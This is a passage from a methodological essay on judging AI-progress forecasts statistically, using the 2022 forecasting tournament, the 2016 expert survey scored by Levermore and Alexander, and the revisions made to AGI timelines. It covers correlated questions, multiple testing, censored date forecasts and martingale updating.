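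Nobody knows the right value of ρ for AI questions, and 0.3 is only an illustration. One year of outcomes isn't enough to estimate it, because luck that affects all of a year's questions looks the same as an error shared by all the forecasts. Anyone checking forecasts should report the result for several values, such as 0, 0.3 and 0.5.

### Four surprises in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a good test case because people often cite its AI results as proof that forecasters underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. They were experts in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and biology, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025, and the institute published the scores in September 2025.

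On four AI questions, progress was faster than the participants expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the outcomes:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, multiple-choice exams | 7.2% | 25% |
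| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These percentages are ambiguous because a benchmark score can take many values, and the institute's summary doesn't define the "probability" of the one that occurred. If it means the probability of a score at least that high, the rank is 100 minus the percentage, and the superforecasters' ranks are 90.7, 92.8, 79.9 and 97.7. If it means the probability of a range containing the score, a low figure may be normal. A forecaster who divides the scale into ten equally likely ranges gives 10% to every outcome, including the least surprising one. The Olympiad question, about the year of a first gold medal, has the same ambiguity between "by 2025" and "in 2025". The summary does state that the benchmark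 scores were well above what participants anticipated, so the forecasts were too low, but it's unclear by how much.

On the first reading, the superforecasters' mean rank is 90 and the experts' is 75. This table gives the two-sided probability that calibrated forecasters would get a mean rank at least that far from 50.

| Correlation between the four ranks | Effective sample size | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
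|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.002 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 1 (a single surprise) | 1 | 0.19 | 0.49 |

The superforecasters' result is impressive if the questions are independent and unremarkable if they are really one question. The experts' result isn't significant even in the first row. A high correlation is plausible here, since two of the four questions are about mathematics and language models produced the benchmark scores on the other two. (The two middle rows use a bell-curve approximation, which is crude for four ranks.)

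The participants weren't independent of one another either. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that participants in the tournament first forecast alone, then debated in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Each superforecaster group then merged with an expert group, debated again and resubmitted its forecasts. Discussion like this spreads assumptions as well as good arguments. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants agreed significantly more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risks, so most of them were more likely to share a mistake on the near-term questions.

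Anyone who planned in 2022 around a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025 would still have planned badly, and the other three forecasts missed in the same direction. The four outcomes are strong evidence that this group underestimated AI progress over the next three years. The tournament is much weaker evidence about whether superforecasters or experts habitually forecast AI progress too late, because that also depends on other years and other groups.

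Four outcomes above a forecaster's medians are much weaker evidence of a habit of forecasting late if they all reflect one surprise, as a rough calculation shows. Outcomes land above the median 50% of the time for a forecaster with sound medians, and 69% of the time for one who is habitually half a standard deviation late. If the four outcomes are independent, all four landing above the median is 0.69⁴/0.5⁴, or about 3.7, times as likely with the late forecaster. Someone who started out thinking the two kinds of forecaster equally likely should then be 79% confident that this one is habitually late. If the four outcomes amount to one surprise, the ratio is only 0.69/0.5, or about 1.4, and the same person should be 58% confident.

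Other checks would help if they were independent, but some overlap. Steinhardt's forecasts were also about MATH and MMLU, so the misses he recorded partly repeat the tournament's. His experiment gives one hint that the habit of underestimating progress can fade. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated in the experiment's second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress, though this contrast is based on the same two benchmarks.

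AI Digest's survey for 2025 is a more independent check because it used different forecasters and benchmarks, and its median forecasts weren't all too low. The largest miss among the benchmarks was on Cybench. Epoch AI guessed from respondents' written reasons that some hadn't extrapolated the existing trend and that others had overestimated how reluctant companies would be to publish high scores on a cybersecurity test. The second mistake was about what companies would publish, so it's weak evidence of whether people expect AI itself to progress slowly.

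The tournament's climate questions are also evidence against the idea that forecasters generally expect technology to progress too slowly. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had a median forecast of 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both subjects, so their forecasts were closer on AI and further off on climate. Their higher probabilities on the four AI outcomes therefore aren't clear evidence that they understood AI better.

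The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. A sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, a difference large enough to detect with 38 questions.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which simple rules predict well. The comparison combines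 all subjects, so it doesn't show that extending a trend would have predicted the four AI outcomes.

The averages of 9.7% and 24.6% also have a selection problem, because they cover only these four questions and leave out other resolved questions about AI progress. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. The outcomes will be new, but the forecasts date from 2022, so a wrong assumption made then could cause more errors that look like fresh confirmation.

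### Splitting the questions without fooling yourself

Checking categories separately can reveal errors that cancel in the total, but each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm. With four independent categories and a 5% test on each, a calibrated forecaster fails at least one test 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19% of the time. With 20 categories, that rises to 64%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with four categories each p-value must be 0.0125 or lower. It works even if the tests are correlated. Holm's version is just as safe and slightly more powerful. The checker sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.05/4, 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05, stopping at the first one above its threshold. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, three categories would count as significant without a correction. Only the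 first is significant under Bonferroni, but the first two are under Holm, because 0.015 is below 0.0167 and 0.03 is above 0.025.

Prieto's three comparisons with benchmarks all have p-values below 0.01, so they would remain significant after a correction for three tests. Dillon's shortfall of yes-or-no events would not remain significant after a correction for even two. Neither correction accounts for the correlation between questions within a category, which makes the original p-values too small.

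*The copier line* gives a recent, larger example. It examines whether any forecaster on ForecastBench beats a baseline on questions taken from prediction markets. After correcting for 527 tests, none does, though an AI system listed as Cassi-2026-05-10 and the median superforecaster come close. Without a correction, about 26 of 527 independent tests would be significant at the 5% level even if no forecaster really differed from the baseline. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0001 for each test, and a forecaster with a modest real advantage could easily fail to reach that.

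The number of tests includes unreported ones, and repeating the check every few months adds more. Splitting the questions into categories also reduces statistical power. With thirty independent questions, a checker has a four in five chance of detecting a mean rank of 65. With three categories of ten, the mean rank in a category has to be about 76 for the same chance of detection, or 80 after a Bonferroni correction. It is better to name two or three categories beforehand and treat any others as ideas to test on later questions.

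### Resampling whole years

Checkers often get a margin of error by bootstrapping. They draw questions at random from their sample, with replacement, until they have as many as they started with, then compute the mean rank. They repeat this thousands of times, and the spread of the means estimates the standard error. Because drawing questions one at a time treats them as independent, checkers should preserve the correlation by drawing whole clusters, such as all the questions from one year or all those whose outcome came from the same model.

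For example, suppose there are six questions in each of five years, and the yearly mean ranks are 85, 40, 78, 45 and 77. The overall mean is 65. If the individual ranks are as spread out as calibrated ones would be, drawing questions separately gives a standard error of about 5 points and a 95% interval from 55 to 75. This interval is entirely above 50, the mean expected from calibrated forecasts, which suggests late forecasts. Drawing whole years gives a standard error of about 8, but this is too small with only five years. Calculating directly from the five yearly means gives 9.3. With five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from 39 to 91. It includes 50, so it no longer suggests late forecasts.

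In this example, the variance of the yearly means is about three times what it would be if the questions were independent, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.4. Five years is too little data to estimate ρ precisely.

Cluster resampling fails with very few clusters. Three years allow only ten different combinations, and with a single year every draw is the same, so the standard error wrongly comes out as zero. A checker with few years can instead use a sign test on the yearly means. This needs at least six years on the same side, for the same reason that a sign test on single questions needs six questions.

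The choice of cluster also matters. *The copier line* points out that ForecastBench's human scores come from a single round of forecasting in July 2024. Hundreds of questions from one round may be enough to rank the people in it, but the whole round counts as one cluster when judging how human forecasters do in general.

### How many bars to draw

The shape of a histogram depends on the number of bars as well as on the ranks. The ranks for Dillon's 16 numeric questions form a U when the scale is cut into quarters, but two level bars when it is cut in half. A chi-square test, which compares the counts with the expected ones, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the four bars and 1 for the two. Two bars can only show whether the ranks lean toward one end of the scale, so they hide the overconfidence that the U shows.

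Too many bars are just as misleading. With 30 independent ranks and ten bars, a calibrated forecaster has at least one empty bar 37% of the time, which a reader may mistake for miscalibration. With five bars, the chance of an empty bar is less than 1%. A common rule of thumb is to expect at least five ranks per bar, which allows six bars for 30 ranks and three for 16. Correlated questions need even fewer bars because their ranks clump together.

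When the forecaster published only quartiles, the bars should end at the quartiles, since any other boundary requires interpolation. The checker should always choose the number of bars before seeing the ranks, because trying four, five, eight and ten bars and keeping the most striking picture amounts to running four tests. A plot of the sorted ranks against an even spread needs no bars and is usually better when there are fewer than about 30 questions.

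### Reporting fewer than ten questions

When there are fewer than ten questions, the most useful thing to publish is the whole list, with the date of each forecast, its median and interval, the outcome, the rank, and the model or event that produced the outcome. Readers can then see whether, for example, six of the results came from one model.

With so few questions, a histogram isn't worth drawing, and a percentage such as "86% of forecasts were too late" sounds more precise than "six out of seven". It is better to report the raw count with its exact sign-test probability, and the mean rank with its standard error under more than one value of ρ. The checker should also state how large a bias toward early or late forecasts the sample could have revealed, so that readers don't mistake a failure to detect bias for proof that there was none.

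The result of a hypothetical seven-question check might read: "Six of seven outcomes, all from 2026, were above the median forecast (two-sided probability 0.125). One model produced four of them. The mean rank was 71, with a standard error of 11 points if the questions are independent and 18 if their correlation is 0.3. Even if the questions were independent, the true mean rank would have to be about 80 for this check to detect the lean four times in five."

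## Forecasts of dates when many events have not yet happened

A date forecast can't be ranked exactly until its event happens. Until then, statisticians call the forecast censored, meaning we know only that the event will come later than today. We can still narrow down the rank. If a forecaster gave an event a 30% chance of happening by now and it hasn't happened, the rank will be below 70.

### Why the resolved questions make forecasters look late

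Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster forecasts dates for 100 unrelated milestones, each with a 30% chance of arriving by the day of the check. About 30 arrive, all before their median dates, because those dates are still in the future. If a milestone's rank is the percentage of probability its forecast gave to later dates, these 30 have ranks from 70 to 100, with an average of 85. A checker who looked only at them would conclude that the forecasts were much too late. The other 70 milestones will have the lower ranks, but they may take decades to resolve.

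Dillon's study of Metaculus included 41 date questions, of which seven had resolved. Six of those seven events came before the community's median date, and five of the six came before the 25th percentile. To avoid this selection effect, Dillon also looked at how many of the 41 events the community had expected by then. The expected numbers below follow from the edges of his probability bands.

| Chance the community gave of resolving by the check | Questions | Expected to resolve | Resolved |
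|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |
| All | 41 | 5.75 to 16 | 7 |

The three events in the first row could only have come before their 25th percentiles, because those dates hadn't arrived yet. For the same reason, the event in the second row could only have come before its median. So four of the six events that came surprisingly soon would have looked that way however good the forecasts were. Only three resolved questions could have fallen on either side of their medians, and two fell before and one after.

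The full set of questions weakly suggests that the forecasts were too early. On the 11 questions with at least a 25% chance, the community expected between 5.75 and 8.5 events, and four happened. If the true chances were at the bottom of each band, four or fewer would happen about 20% of the time. If they were in the middle, it would be about 3%. According to comments on the site, one of the unresolved questions in the last band perhaps should have resolved, which would weaken the evidence further. The 30 questions with lower chances add little, because three of those events happened, which is compatible with any expected number from about one to seven.

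Forecasts with a fixed deadline have the same problem if someone scores them too soon. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions for 2026 with five months of the year left. One was that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Over the summer, the author decided that this prediction had clearly failed, but then found the case more ambiguous. A prediction that something won't happen by the end of the year can fail in July but can't succeed until the year ends, so early scoring identifies the predictions that were too late before it can confirm any that were right.

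### Ranking an event within the time available

One remedy is to compare each event only with the dates on which it could have happened by the time of the check. Let T be the day of the check and t the day of the event. If the forecast is calibrated, F(t) is uniform between 0 and 1. Among events that have happened by T, it can't exceed F(T), so for any p up to F(T):

P(F(t) ≤ p, given t ≤ T) = p / F(T).

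This means that F(t)/F(T) is uniform between 0 and 1 for the events that have happened.

Suppose a forecast gave an event a 20% chance of happening by the day it did happen, and a 30% chance of happening by the day of the check. The event is at the 20th percentile of the full date distribution, which looks surprisingly early. Among only the dates up to the check, it is at the 67th percentile (0.20/0.30 = 0.67), which is a little late for an event that happened in that window. If the scale is reversed so that high ranks mean fast progress, the event's rank falls from 80 to 33.

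For the 30 milestones in the earlier example, these conditional ranks would be spread evenly and average 50, as they should for a calibrated forecaster. The day of the check has to be fixed in advance, because if an event prompts someone to run the check that same day, t equals T and the event gets a rank of 0, whatever the forecast was.

This remedy has a serious weakness: it ignores the events that haven't happened. A forecaster who gave 100 events a 30% chance each, and saw only five of them happen, could still get evenly spread conditional ranks from the five. The conditional rank also barely depends on how far away the forecaster thought the events were. For example, two forecasters might each assume a constant yearly chance of an event, one with a median of 20 years and the other with a median of 50. If the event happens after three years and the check is after five, it falls at the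 10th percentile of the first forecast and the 4th of the second, but the conditional percentiles are 62 and 61. For distant events, the conditional rank therefore mostly shows whether the events came early or late in the period before the check.

### Counting the events that were due

The other remedy uses every question, resolved or not. Each forecast implies a probability Fᵢ(T) that its event has happened by the date of the check, T. The checker can therefore treat the forecasts like Dillon's yes-or-no questions and compare the expected number of events with the observed number. If more events happened than expected, the forecasts were too late.

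A checker can combine timing and count in one set of ranks by giving each event that has happened its ordinary rank, 100(1 − F(t)), and each event that hasn't a random rank between 0 and 100(1 − F(T)). Calibrated forecasts then give ranks spread evenly from 0 to 100. The random draws add noise, so the count is usually easier to interpret.

The best-known forecasts to check this way come from a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The survey covered 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Respondents estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. For transcribing speech as well as a typical human, the median answers were 5, 10 and 20 years.

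Levermore (2023) scored these forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. He therefore allowed a year for the work and compared what had happened by February 2023 with the forecasts for the first 5.5 years. He estimated each task's probability by eye and sorted the tasks into six groups:

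expected number = 4 × 0.05 + 14 × 0.15 + 6 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.80 + 1 × 0.90 = 9.35.

He judged that 10 tasks had been done. If the tasks are independent, the variance Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) for the same groups is

4 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 14 × 0.15 × 0.85 + 6 × 0.30 × 0.70 + 5 × 0.55 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.80 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 4.88,

and its square root, the standard deviation, is 2.2. Any count from 5 to 13 would therefore be within two standard deviations of the forecast.

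Forecasts with a sizeable error could also have produced this excellent-looking result. The next table shows what the experts would have expected if all their dates had been earlier or later by the same factor. Its figures come from interpolating each task's published dates with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of years. This method gives 9.2 for the original forecasts, close to Levermore's estimate.

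| Forecast dates | Expected by the check | Standard deviation | Where the observed 10 falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 4.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 standard deviations above |
| 1.2 times later | 6.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 above |
| As stated | 9.2 | 2.2 | 0.4 above |
| 1.2 times sooner | 12.1 | 2.3 | 0.9 below |
| 1.5 times sooner | 15.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 below |

If the tasks are independent, the count rules out an error of 50% in either direction but not one of 20%. With a correlation of only 0.1 between tasks, the standard deviation for the original forecasts rises to about 4.2. The observed count of 10 is then 1.8 standard deviations above the count expected from forecasts 1.5 times later and 1.3 below the count expected from forecasts 1.5 times sooner, so it no longer rules out either error.

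### What the Brier scores add

Levermore tested the same shifts with Brier scores, where lower is better. In the corrected version of the post, the experts score 0.21 and dates 1.5 times sooner score 0.29. Dates 1.5 times later score 0.26 in the summary but 0.27 in the body. In the first version, the experts scored 0.19. Its summary listed 0.26 for the later dates and 0.27 for the sooner ones, and its body swapped those two numbers. The original forecasts score best in every version, and Levermore concluded that the experts would have been less accurate if they had been more or less bullish.

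He rounded each probability down to the nearest one the experts had been asked about, so a forecast of a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10 counts as 10% at 5.5 years. Interpolating instead gives 0.22 for the original forecasts, 0.24 for the later ones and 0.26 for the sooner ones. The order is the same, but neither gap is distinguishable from chance, because their standard errors are about 0.03 and 0.04 even if the tasks are independent.

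The experts' score also gives little evidence of whether they knew which tasks would come first. Someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 29% chance, which implies the same expected total as the experts' forecasts, would have scored about 0.215. Levermore instead shuffled the experts' forecasts among the tasks at random and got 0.31 from one shuffle, which he took as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would progress fastest. But under his rounding rule, the average over all shuffles would be about 0.27. Shuffled forecasts are also easy to beat, because shuffling assigns confident predictions to the wrong tasks.

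### Feasible or publicly done

The count of 10 depends on judgments about which people disagreed. Levermore's own 90% interval for the number of tasks achieved was 7 to 15. The experts' forecasts would have been about one standard deviation too early if the count were 7, and about 2.6 standard deviations too late if it were 15.

The main difficulty is that the experts forecast when tasks would be feasible, while Levermore counted a task only if someone had publicly done it, which is a stricter test. The experts put a 90% chance on AI beating the best human players of Angry Birds within six years, and it hadn't done so. Levermore thought this was mostly because labs hadn't seriously tried. In reply to a reader, he guessed that if labs had attempted four of the tasks a year earlier (Angry Birds, a set of Atari games, folding laundry and learning Go from few games), there was a 40–50% chance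 they would have achieved two. Counting a feasible task as not done because no one attempted it makes the experts look more bullish than they were.

Other disputes were about what counted as success. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat 99.8% of StarCraft players but not the very best. Levermore first counted this as a success, then changed his mind. He also accepted that ChatGPT could explain moves in computer games, so the total number of successes stayed at 10. The experts' Brier score worsened from 0.19 to 0.21 entirely because of the explanation task, for which their forecast counted as 10%. They had given the StarCraft task a 50% chance, which scores 0.25 whether or not the task is achieved.

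He didn't count high-school history essays as a success, because he found no public case of an essay written entirely by ChatGPT getting high marks. Some readers disagreed, and counting that task would have given 11 successes and a Brier score of 0.24. People also argued about whether a language model trained on public code could be said to write a sorting algorithm from examples alone, and whether speech recognition matched a typical person in a noisy room. Changing any one of these judgments wouldn't change the verdict, but changing several in the same direction could.

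### Six too early and six too late

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander compared the year each of the same tasks was achieved with the experts' median year. He counted six forecasts that were too early and six that were too late, and saw no consistent bias. However, his table lists up to eight tasks that were not achieved by their median dates, depending on whether a delay of half a year counts.

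All six of the tasks that came sooner than expected had a median of 2026. In 2023, a 2026 forecast could already have proved too late, but it could not yet have proved too early. Nine other tasks with the same median were still undecided. Comparing dates with medians is fair only for tasks whose median has passed, because selecting tasks this way doesn't depend on the outcomes. Nine tasks in Alexander's table had medians before 2023. One arrived on time, three arrived up to a year late, and five hadn't arrived. The experts were too early on this group, though the three short delays would not count as errors under Levermore's one-year allowance.

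For the 15 tasks with a median forecast of 2026, we can compare how many the experts would have expected to be done by Levermore's cutoff with how many were. They would have expected about 2.2, and six were done, so these forecasts were too late. The even split therefore seems to combine some forecasts that were too early with others that were too late.

Subject matter may explain this better than the length of the forecast. Levermore thought AI had progressed faster than expected in text and coding and slower in games and robotics. Ten of the tasks involve playing games or controlling robots. The interpolated forecasts imply 4.2 of these would be done, but only poker was. Of the other 22 tasks, the forecasts imply 5.0 would be done, and nine were. Each gap is more than two standard deviations if the tasks are independent. But Levermore noticed the pattern after grading the outcomes, and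 most of the short-range forecasts were about games or robots, so we can't use these tasks to tell the two explanations apart.

Alexander also said that only one outcome, Angry Birds, fell outside the range the experts were confident in. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the 90% dates had passed for only three tasks by early 2023, and Angry Birds was one of them.

The opposite conclusion, that forecasts in the survey's 2022 repeat were too late, has a similar flaw. Alexander found that nine tasks had been achieved earlier than the respondents' median dates and none later, but none could have been later because the earliest median was 2024. Better evidence is that respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being achieved so soon. A 10% chance for each of the 32 tasks would imply 3.2 achievements. However, at least three of the nine had been achieved before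 the survey began, which shows that respondents were out of date but doesn't test their foresight. Excluding those three leaves six achievements among 29 tasks, compared with the 2.9 expected at 10% each. This still suggests that the forecasts were too late, but much less strongly than Alexander's count does.

### How the wording of a question moves the date

A date forecast also depends on how the survey question is worded. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* explains that half the respondents estimate the year by which a milestone will have a given probability of being reached (the fixed-probabilities wording), and the other half estimate the probability that it will be reached by a given year (the fixed-years wording). Answers to the two wordings should describe the same distribution, but they often don't.

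In 2016, respondents who saw the first wording gave AI a 50% chance of composing a top-40 song within ten years, while those who saw the second gave it a 27.5% chance. If the song had arrived exactly ten years after the survey, its rank would be 50 by the first wording and 72.5 by the second. For machines that outperform people at every task, the median answer was 40 years for a 50% chance with one wording, and a 30% chance in 40 years with the other.

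According to the survey paper, the fixed-years wording consistently produced later forecasts. Levermore checked ten of the narrow tasks and found that this wording gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two. His scoring used only the fixed-probabilities answers. If the other half of the respondents, who got the fixed-years wording, generally expected the tasks later, their expected count of successes would be below 9, and the actual count of 10 would make their forecasts look too late as well.

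Describing the milestone differently has a much larger effect. Grace and colleagues reported a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years, but a 50% chance of it automating all jobs only within 120 years. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) found the same contradiction in 2023, with dates of 2047 and 2116. AI Impacts ran the newest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Its dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

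The same researchers' forecasts can look too early or too late, depending on which one of these dates a check uses. For the two probability wordings, the simplest solution is to average the distributions before computing the rank. In the song example, this gives a 39% chance within ten years and a rank of 61. For tasks and jobs, respondents may have pictured different events, so averaging makes less sense and it is better to give both ranks.

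### The ten-year mark

By 2026, ten years had passed since the 2016 survey, which makes a better check possible. Interpolating from the published dates, about 19 of the 32 tasks would be expected to be feasible within ten years, with a standard deviation of 2.3 if the tasks are independent. Levermore wrote in 2023 that he would probably update his scoring in a year, but no later version seems to have appeared. A ten-year scoring would be due in mid-2027 under his one-year allowance for feasible tasks.

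Fifteen of the tasks have a median forecast of exactly ten years. Moving the cutoff by a few months could change whether these forecasts look early or late, so scorers should set the cutoff before they start grading.

The ten-year mark also allows a direct test of the two question wordings. The fixed-years questions asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 50 years, so the ten-year answers need no interpolation. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, also found that the wording changed the forecasts, but did not determine which wording is better calibrated. Scoring both sets of answers against the same 32 outcomes would give some evidence, but the two expected counts would have to differ by several tasks to clearly favour one wording.

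## Comparing revised forecasts with earlier ones

Nobody can yet rank a forecast of AGI (AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) against an outcome, so people often check where a forecaster's new median falls in their old forecast instead. As before, a high rank means faster progress, so a new median sooner than the old one ranks above 50. If the old forecast has a tail running past 2080, moving the median from 2030 to 2033 may lower its rank only from 50 to 45, even though three years sounds like a big change.

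This comparison measures how far forecasters have changed their minds relative to the uncertainty they originally stated. It can reveal uncertainty ranges that were too narrow or revisions that were too large, but not whether a forecast was too early or too late, because the new median is also a forecast.

### How far a median should move

Suppose you give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035. If you expected to say 50% next year, you would already have a reason to say 50% today. So the average of the probabilities you might give next year, weighted by how likely each one is, must be 40%. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. A rational forecaster's probabilities can change a lot, but not in a direction anyone could have predicted from what the forecaster already knew.

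It's tempting to conclude that new medians should be spread evenly over the old distribution, as outcomes should. They shouldn't, because a year's news removes only part of the uncertainty. Let X be the outcome, M the centre of the old forecast and C the centre of the new one. Then

X − M = (C − M) + (X − C).

The first part is what the forecaster learned and the second is what they still don't know. For a rational forecaster the two are uncorrelated, since any pattern linking them would be a reason to adjust C. Their variances therefore add up:

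old variance = variance of the move + average remaining variance.

If the news removes a share r of the old variance, the variance of the median's move is r times the old variance, so its standard deviation is √r times the old one. With r = 10%, that is 0.316 old standard deviations. The 25th percentile of a bell curve lies 0.674 standard deviations from the centre, so a median that moves to the old 25th percentile has moved 0.674/0.316 = 2.1 times the standard deviation of such moves. A rational forecaster would move at least that far, in either direction, about 3% of the time.

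| Variance removed by the news | Where 95% of new medians should rank | Chance of landing outside the old middle half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33–67 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 27–73 | 3% |
| 25% | 16–84 | 18% |
| 50% | 8–92 | 34% |
| 100% | 2.5–97.5 | 50% |

In the last row, the news settles the question, so the new median equals the outcome and the ranks are evenly spread. The table assumes bell-shaped forecasts. For date forecasts, it is usually the logarithm of the time remaining that follows a bell curve.

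Nobody knows r for a year of AI news, and comparing the widths of successive forecasts doesn't determine it. In December 2025 Eli Lifland's 80% interval for an automated coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085, and in August 2026 it ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The interval shrank from about 58 years to 43, but the ratio of the time until its late end to the time until its early end grew from about 39 to 53. When a reader asked whether a year of data should reduce the uncertainty, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty could grow if timelines lengthened, because the distribution has a long tail of late dates.

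### A year in which nothing happens

The passage of time without the event should itself move a forecast later. If a forecast gave the event a probability F of happening by now, and it hasn't happened, the forecaster should discard those dates and rescale the rest. With no other news, the new median is the date by which the old forecast gave the event a probability of (1 + F)/2, so its rank is 50(1 − F). Kokotajlo's forecast at the end of 2025 gave roughly a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026. A year without it would move his median to a rank of about 45.

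The effect becomes large over longer periods. If an event has the same chance of happening every year and a median of ten years, then after five years without it the median is still ten years away. The median date has moved five years later and has a rank of 35, though the forecaster has made no mistake. A constant yearly chance keeps the median the same number of years away until the event happens, a pattern people sometimes mock in AGI forecasts.

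This drift is consistent with the martingale rule. In the same example, the chance of the event happening by the end of year ten starts at 50%. After one year, it has either risen to 100%, which happens 6.7% of the time, or fallen to 46.4%, so the average is still 50%. The drift appears only because we are looking at cases where the event hasn't happened, much as looking only at resolved date questions makes forecasters seem late.

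An unchanged median also needs explaining. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 in both December 2022 and January 2025. Two years without AGI should have pushed it slightly later, so he must have seen other news that moved it earlier by about as much.

### Medians, means and modes

The martingale rule applies exactly to probabilities and means, but not to medians. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI arrives in 2030 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2060, and will soon learn which. The median is 2030 today. Once the forecaster learns the date, the median will be either 2030 or 2060, with an expected value of 2042, which is 12 years later than today's median. The mean is 2042 today, and its expected value after the news is also 2042. But means are hard to use for AGI because they depend on the far tail and don't exist if the event might never happen. The probability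 of AGI by a fixed date avoids both problems, and forecasters who want others to check their revisions should publish several of these probabilities.

Modes are even more misleading. If a forecaster gives an event a constant yearly chance, the most likely single year is always the next one, even if the median is ten years away. Someone who compared that forecaster's mode with their median would see a delay of about nine years, even though the forecaster hadn't changed their mind.

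News coverage of *AI 2027* made this mistake. The scenario's date was close to its authors' most likely year, as Lifland reiterated in the podcast interview *50* (AXRP, 2026), but their medians were later. When the group released a new model in December 2025, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, relaying the Guardian, reported that the forecast for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s.

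AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that the Guardian and several other newspapers compared an old mode with the new model's output when every parameter is set to its median. That output is neither a mode nor the median of the simulated dates, and it can differ a good deal from that median. The website's default settings were also Lifland's, but the articles presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. Both forecasters had moved later, but the newspapers measured the change wrongly. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. If a bare year means the middle of that year, those are delays of about 2.5 and 3.5 years.

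### A test for changing your mind too much

An economists' test can judge a series of probabilities without knowing the outcome or the news behind each change. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as π(1 − π), where π is the current probability. Uncertainty is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They prove that a rational person's expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Over one step from π to π′, the difference between the two is

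(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′),

which averages zero because π′ averages π.

The paper's example is the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses. It starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to 0% and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty.

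When people overreact to news or forget what they knew before, their forecasts move too much for the certainty they gain, and when they underreact, their forecasts move too little. In a set of forecasts by more than three thousand people on nearly 300 geopolitical events, Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. In prices on the betting exchange Betfair, the two were nearly equal after they removed changes that looked like trading noise.

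The test would need far more data than AGI forecasters have published. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using it only when the total movement is at least 3. A revision of 10 percentage points adds 0.01, so reaching 3 would take 300 such revisions. The test also can't detect predictable revisions that start from 50%, because 2π − 1 is zero there. Someone who repeatedly started at 50% and moved to 75% would pass, even though the direction of each revision was predictable.

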